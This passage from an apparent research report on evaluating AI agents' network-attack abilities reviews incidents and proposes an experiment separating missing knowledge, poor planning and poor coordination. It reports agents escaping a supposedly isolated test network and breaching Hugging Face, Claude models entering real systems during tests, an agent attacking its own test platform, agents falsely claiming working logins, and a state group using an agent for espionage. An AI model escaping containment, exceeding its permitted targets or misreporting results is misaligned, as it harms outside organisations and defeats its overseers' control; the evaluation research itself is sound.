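If the defender notices one failed try in 50, an agent that succeeds on nine tries in ten completes the chain 93 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds on three in ten completes it only 23 per cent of the time. Without a defender, $d$ is zero and every agent finishes eventually, so both would get a perfect score if the budget were generous. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12 on Zero Energy are therefore compatible with either kind of agent.

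### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded against a small number of them. The model gathered information about the targets, looked for weaknesses, collected logins and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

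The campaign answers one of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's doubts, since a capable group did choose to use an agent. It is weaker evidence that the model could plan a long operation, because people chose the targets, built the software around the model and approved the moves between important stages. Those decisions may have included much of the planning, even if they were a small share of the work.

The operation had to wait for human responses, but they came from the people running it. Anthropic did not report how long the model waited or whether it lost track of anything in the meantime. It also did not name the victims or give an exact number of successes. The model sometimes claimed to have logins that did not work, or presented public information as secret. Anthropic regarded these errors, which resemble ARTEMIS's false reports, as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

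### The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intruder in its systems in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company could not identify the model. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. They had been taking a cyber skills test on a network that was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

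According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in software on the test network. They found Hugging Face users' logins exposed online and used them, along with weaknesses in the company's systems, to get further in. Between 11 and 13 July they gained administrator-level access to part of those systems and copied four private collections of code. They were looking for material that would help them with the test. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets.

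The Hugging Face intrusion is strong evidence that agents can complete a long attack chain against a real company without a person directing them. Nobody had set up an attack route for the agents, and Hugging Face had not agreed to a test. The agents also got into the company from outside, a stage that the published runs on "The Last Ones" and Zero Energy mostly left out.

The intrusion is much weaker evidence about what a single agent can do. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had shared information and about 700 had joined the attack. If 700 agents worked independently and each had a one-in-200 chance of finding a way in, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. These agents also passed on what they found, so one agent's success could help all the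 others. The intrusion therefore shows that agents can coordinate well enough to build on each other's results, at least when there are hundreds of them and some can fail without stopping the attack.

The models were also atypical. OpenAI (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research prototype it had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, although it later failed every attempt on Zero Energy. So a model that fails on a difficult range may still contribute to an attack on a real company, particularly alongside a stronger model.

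The agents may have had an advantage in getting out of the test network. OpenAI had found an earlier break-in to the same internal software and blocked the route on 5 and 6 July, but by 9 July agents had found another. The prototype did part of its training while agents could still reach the internet through that software, so it may have learned then that such routes existed, whereas an outside attacker would have had to find that out.

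The published chronology contains little evidence that the agents had to wait for anyone. They found working logins on 10 July and were extracting data from Hugging Face's systems the next day. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports about 17,600 actions over five days, 44 per cent of them on Saturday 11 July.

A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in an earlier run on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided to let it continue. OpenAI did not detect the activity connected with the July intrusion until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Hugging Face noticed sooner, with the help of AI software that sorts security alerts, and has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. The intrusion shows that agents can move faster than defenders respond, but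 it barely tests whether agents can cope when their own results arrive late.

OpenAI says the agents also tried other attacks that failed. Nobody knows how far the agents would have got if Hugging Face's staff had responded within the first hour, or if each agent had worked alone.

### Other tests that reached outside systems

In May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI training run found six exposed logins and used them to set up a project on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this smaller case was connected with the intrusion in July.

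Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cyber tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

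These cases show that agents can get into some ordinary systems, even when nobody has chosen those systems as targets. They are weaker evidence about long operations, since none is known to have involved waiting days for another person's response. It would also help to know how many outside systems the models tried and failed to enter.

Agents can stray from their targets in a closed test too. When defenders blocked the attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, it attacked the platform running the test, and the researchers had to explicitly declare that platform off limits. A real network has many more systems that a blocked agent could attack, so tests that confine the agent to its intended targets may understate what it would try.

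### Why incidents do not give a success rate

The public hears about an attack only if somebody detects it, recognises that an AI agent carried it out and decides to publish. Successful and failed attacks do not have the same chance of getting that far. If a share $a$ of successful attacks and a share $b$ of failed ones become public, then

$$\frac{\text{published successes}}{\text{published failures}} = \frac{a}{b} \times \frac{\text{actual successes}}{\text{actual failures}}$$

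Published incidents could make agents look more or less successful than they are, because nobody knows what share of successful attacks, or of failed ones, becomes public. Suppose agents make 1,100 attacks and 100 succeed, a success rate of about 9 per cent. If 20 per cent of the successes and 1 per cent of the failures become public, people will read about 20 successes and 10 failures, an apparent success rate of two-thirds. If the best attackers escape notice, so that only 2 per cent of successes become public, while companies publish 5 per cent of the attacks they stop, people will read about 2 successes and 50 failures, an apparent success rate of about 4 per cent.

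What the public learns about an attack also depends on who holds the records. An AI company can look for misuse of models that run on its own computers, but it cannot see what people do with models they have downloaded. Victims may not be able to tell which model was used in an attack, or whether a person was directing it. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and still could not identify the model. The public knows so much about that intrusion because the company whose agents carried it out kept records and published an account of them, which a criminal group would not have done.

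Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign is unusual in giving the approximate number of targets as well as saying that a few attacks succeeded. Anthropic published the case because it was remarkable, so even an exact success rate for that campaign would be a poor guide to other campaigns.

A single well-documented incident is enough to show that agents can break into a real company, but measuring how often they succeed requires counting the failures too. Without such a count, Lukošiūtė and Swanda's questions about frequency and damage remain largely open. The ARTEMIS study is more useful here than the incidents because Lin and colleagues also reported the systems that found nothing. However, it covers only one network, where the security staff had agreed not to interfere.

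## An experiment that would tell the explanations apart

Researchers have given agents hints, better notes and later starting points, and have tested the effects of delay outside security. But each study used its own models and networks, so nobody can compare the sizes of these effects. A single experiment could compare them by keeping the model, the network and the token budget fixed while separately varying the hints, the delay before results, the quality of the notes on earlier findings, and the starting point.

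### The set-up

The experimenters need to plant a route through the network, because they can't write hints or prepare checkpoints without knowing a solution. The route could have five stages, each dependent on the one before, and the rest of the network could be decoys. The experimenters reset everything before each run. They use the network's logs to decide whether the agent passed a stage, as Booz Allen did, because agents sometimes report successes that never happened.

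An agent may also find a route that nobody planted. Peng and colleagues point out that a later checkpoint, built from the planned solution, may no longer fit the situation the agent has created. The experimenters should decide how to score such cases before the first run.

The experiment needs two kinds of hint, because a hint can supply a missing technique, narrow the search, or do both. A manual would describe every technique the route requires, mixed in with many it doesn't, and would contain nothing about this network. A pointer would name the machine to work on at each stage without explaining how to attack it.

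The delay would apply only to results that show whether an attempt has worked. Ordinary commands would still return at once, and the agent could do other work while it waited. The agent should be told how long results take, since it might otherwise fail only because it didn't know. Any time limit must also grow with the delay, or the agent would have less time to work.

The agent's record would be either its own notes or a complete list, kept by the harness, of everything it has found so far. The list must leave out anything the agent has not yet seen, or it becomes a hint. Both records should be equally long, because long text can itself distract a model. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment with repeated games in which the prompt stayed the same length but invented records of cooperation replaced the history in it. The models became much more cooperative, so the content of the history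 mattered, not just its length.

Finally, the agent would start either at the beginning of the chain or at a checkpoint before one of the five stages. A checkpoint normally comes with an empty history, so the agent has much less to lose track of. Some checkpoint tests should include the long history of an earlier run, to test whether the history causes the trouble. Starting at a later stage can also test skills that an agent never gets to use in a full run. In "Cooling Tower", a start just beyond the office computers where Claude Mythos Preview got stuck would have let AISI test the model's skill with industrial systems.

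### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the expected change in success compared with a baseline in which the agent gets no hints, receives results without delay and has only its own notes. Each column except the last assumes that one limit accounts for nearly all the failures. The last column assumes that the model can already complete chains of this length.

| Change | Missing knowledge | Poor planning | Poor coordination | No limit at this length |
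|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual of techniques | Large gain | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Pointer to the right machine | Little change | Large gain | Little change | Little change |
| Late results | Little change | Loss with either record | Loss mainly with the agent's own notes | Little change |
| Complete record | Little change | Little change | Large gain | Little change |
| Each stage tested from a checkpoint | Keeps failing the same stage | Passes most stages | Passes most stages | Passes nearly all stages |

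The experiment also needs a version in which results arrive late but the agent has a complete record, because delay alone cannot distinguish poor planning from poor coordination. If late results halve the agent's success when it relies on its own notes but make no difference when it has the complete record, the agent was losing track of its findings. If late results halve its success in both cases, it probably makes poor choices while it waits.

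The table has no column for the view that the harness is the limit, because that view concerns where to fix the problem. A harness can supply a manual, a pointer or a record, so a large gain from any of them would support that view and show which part of the harness to improve. If the agent had all three and still failed single stages, the limit would more likely be the model.

### Results that would still be ambiguous

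A pointer to the right machine improves the search, but it also saves the tokens the agent would have used on decoys, leaving more for the rest of the task. UK AISI found gains of up to 59 per cent when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The experimenters should therefore repeat the baseline with a larger budget. If this helps as much as the pointer does, the agent may have lacked only the tokens to keep searching.

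The manual can also narrow the search, even with the unnecessary techniques mixed in. If the agent might otherwise have considered 200 techniques and the manual lists 40, the agent has four-fifths fewer to consider. Giving the agent only the 40 names, without explanations, would test whether this narrowing accounts for the manual's benefit. If the names help as much as the full manual, the model could already use the techniques but hadn't considered them. If only the full manual helps, the model needed the explanations.

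One limit can also hide another. If an agent never gets past the second stage because it lacks a technique, the record cannot help it at the fourth. The record would then seem to make no difference, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the agent has no trouble keeping track. The researcher could avoid this mistake by testing the record from a checkpoint after the second stage, or by testing it together with the manual.

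A complete record may also fail to help because the agent ignores a finding or doesn't know enough to understand it. If the record starts to help once the agent also has the manual, missing knowledge is the better explanation.

A checkpoint test can reveal what a stage requires, so Peng and colleagues recommend running it in two forms. One states the stage's goal, and the other gives only the goal of the whole task. An agent that passes only when told the stage's goal can carry out the stage but has trouble working out that this stage comes next.

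### How many runs it would take

Suppose an agent passes each of the five stages 90 per cent of the time from its checkpoint. Its predicted success on the whole chain is $0.9^5$, or about 59 per cent. If it completes only 30 per cent of full runs, its horizon residual, which compares predicted with observed success, is

$$\Gamma = \ln\frac{0.59}{0.30} \approx 0.68$$

With $m$ full runs and $m$ tests of each stage, Peng and colleagues' approximate formula gives a variance of

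$$\operatorname{Var}(\Gamma) \approx \frac{1}{m}\left(5 \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} + \frac{0.7}{0.3}\right) \approx \frac{2.89}{m}$$

The standard error is the square root of this. The last column of the table gives the chance that an experiment of each size would find a residual different from zero at the 95 per cent level if the true residual is 0.68.

| Full runs, and tests of each stage | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.68 | Chance of detection |
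|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.49 | –0.28 to 1.64 | 28% |
| 40 | 0.27 | 0.15 to 1.20 | 71% |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.21 to 1.15 | 80% |

With 12 trials of each kind, the interval includes zero even though the agent succeeds only about half as often as its stage results predict. With 40 of each, the interval excludes zero, but an experiment of that size would still miss the effect nearly three times in ten. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy 12 times, which was enough to show that the model could solve the range but would be too few to tell the explanations apart.

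The full runs account for four-fifths of the variance. If a full run costs as much as one test of each stage, doing 54 full runs and 26 tests of each stage, instead of 40 of each, would reduce the standard error from 0.27 to 0.25 at the same total cost.

Smaller effects need more runs to detect. If a hint raises success from 30 to 50 per cent, the experimenters would need about 90 full runs with the hint and 90 without it for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Peng and colleagues recommend the variance formula only for planning, because it assumes independent trials. Runs on the same network tend to share the same difficulties, so the true uncertainty is usually larger than the formula gives. It would be better to spread the runs over several networks, because even 1,000 runs on one would reveal little about the others.

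The residual could also change with the choice of stages, since another researcher could reasonably divide the same route into four or seven. Peng and colleagues advise calculating the residual for several sensible divisions and drawing a conclusion only if its sign stays the same. They concede that their method would be much less useful if the sign often changed or if suitable checkpoints were too expensive to build.

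### Practical obstacles

All-or-nothing scores are of little use when an agent always succeeds or always fails, as AISI found with the three models it ran on Zero Energy. Hints cannot raise the score of an agent that always succeeds, though delay could still lower it. If an agent always fails, delay cannot lower its score and the residual has no finite value.

Partial scores preserve more information than completion rates. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" only once in ten attempts but reached step 17 of 32 on average. But TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps need more actions and specialist knowledge, so two extra steps near the end can represent far more progress than two near the start. Reporting a pass rate for each stage would avoid adding up unequal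 steps. The experimenters could also use trial runs to adjust the number of decoys until the agent succeeds about half the time, which leaves room for its success rate to rise or fall.

Published solutions are another source of error. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, warns that models may solve some puzzles because their training data contained the answers. A model that has memorised a walkthrough already has both the manual and the pointer, so neither hint would appear to matter. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may have been harder, so the gap doesn't measure how much the model had memorised, but it is still a good reason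 to use a new network.

Keeping the network secret would keep it out of later models' training data, but would also prevent outsiders from checking whether the hints and checkpoints were fair. Peng and colleagues want researchers to publish how they divided the task, what counts as passing each stage and what each checkpoint reveals. The experimenters could show these details to independent reviewers before the test and publish them after retiring the network.

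The experiment has six versions: the baseline, the manual, the pointer, late results, the complete record, and late results with the complete record. Each version would need 40 full runs and 40 tests of each stage. If five stage tests cost the same as one full run, each version would cost about as much as 80 full runs, and all six about as much as 480. At the median costs that Constantin gives for Zero Energy, the total would be roughly $81,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra or $206,000 with GPT-6 Astra. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, 480 runs would take 308 days one after another, or about 15 days with 20 running at once, not counting the added delays. Each further check, such as the list of names, would add about $13,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff time would probably cost more than the model, since AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy.

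A hint, like a new harness, may change how often a model refuses. If an agent refuses a quarter of its runs and succeeds in 60 per cent of the rest, its recorded success rate is 45 per cent, so a useful hint could appear to do harm if it also made the model refuse more often. Leaving out the refused runs can also mislead if the model refuses most often in difficult ones, so the experimenters should report the success rate both with and without refused runs. Refusal rates differ a good deal between models. When OpenAI tested requests designed to get round its cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. AISI avoided the problem by testing with safeguards disabled, but outside researchers rarely have that access.

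The experiment also needs secure isolation, because in July agents on a supposedly closed test network reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported that some people saw the incident as a "warning shot". Delayed results would keep agents running longer, so staff would have to monitor them longer. Isolation also affects what the experiment measures, because an agent without internet access cannot look up a technique. Missing knowledge may therefore cause more failures than it would for an attacker who is online.

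The experiment should leave out defenders at first, because a defender could also cause a missing result. Once the effect of delay alone is clear, the experimenters could add a defender and measure the difference.

### What evaluators plan to do next

Thesis9 reports that the next version of Zero Energy will start models outside the network in some tests and from a foothold in others. If a model succeeds from the foothold but not from outside, it has trouble getting in. Finding out whether it lacked a technique or searched badly would still require giving it hints. AISI also expects to test models from other companies, and any that solve the range only some of the time would suit this experiment especially well.

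Deng and colleagues propose that future tests measure technical gaps separately from failures of planning and record-keeping. Peng and colleagues suggest starting with an existing benchmark in which the agent's earlier work persists. Researchers would publish the predicted success rate, the observed rate and the uncertainty in the difference between them, then make one change at a time, such as clearing the history or repairing the agent's earlier work. Repairing that work would be harder on a cyber range than in software engineering, because the experimenter must restore every machine, login and connection to its state at the same moment.
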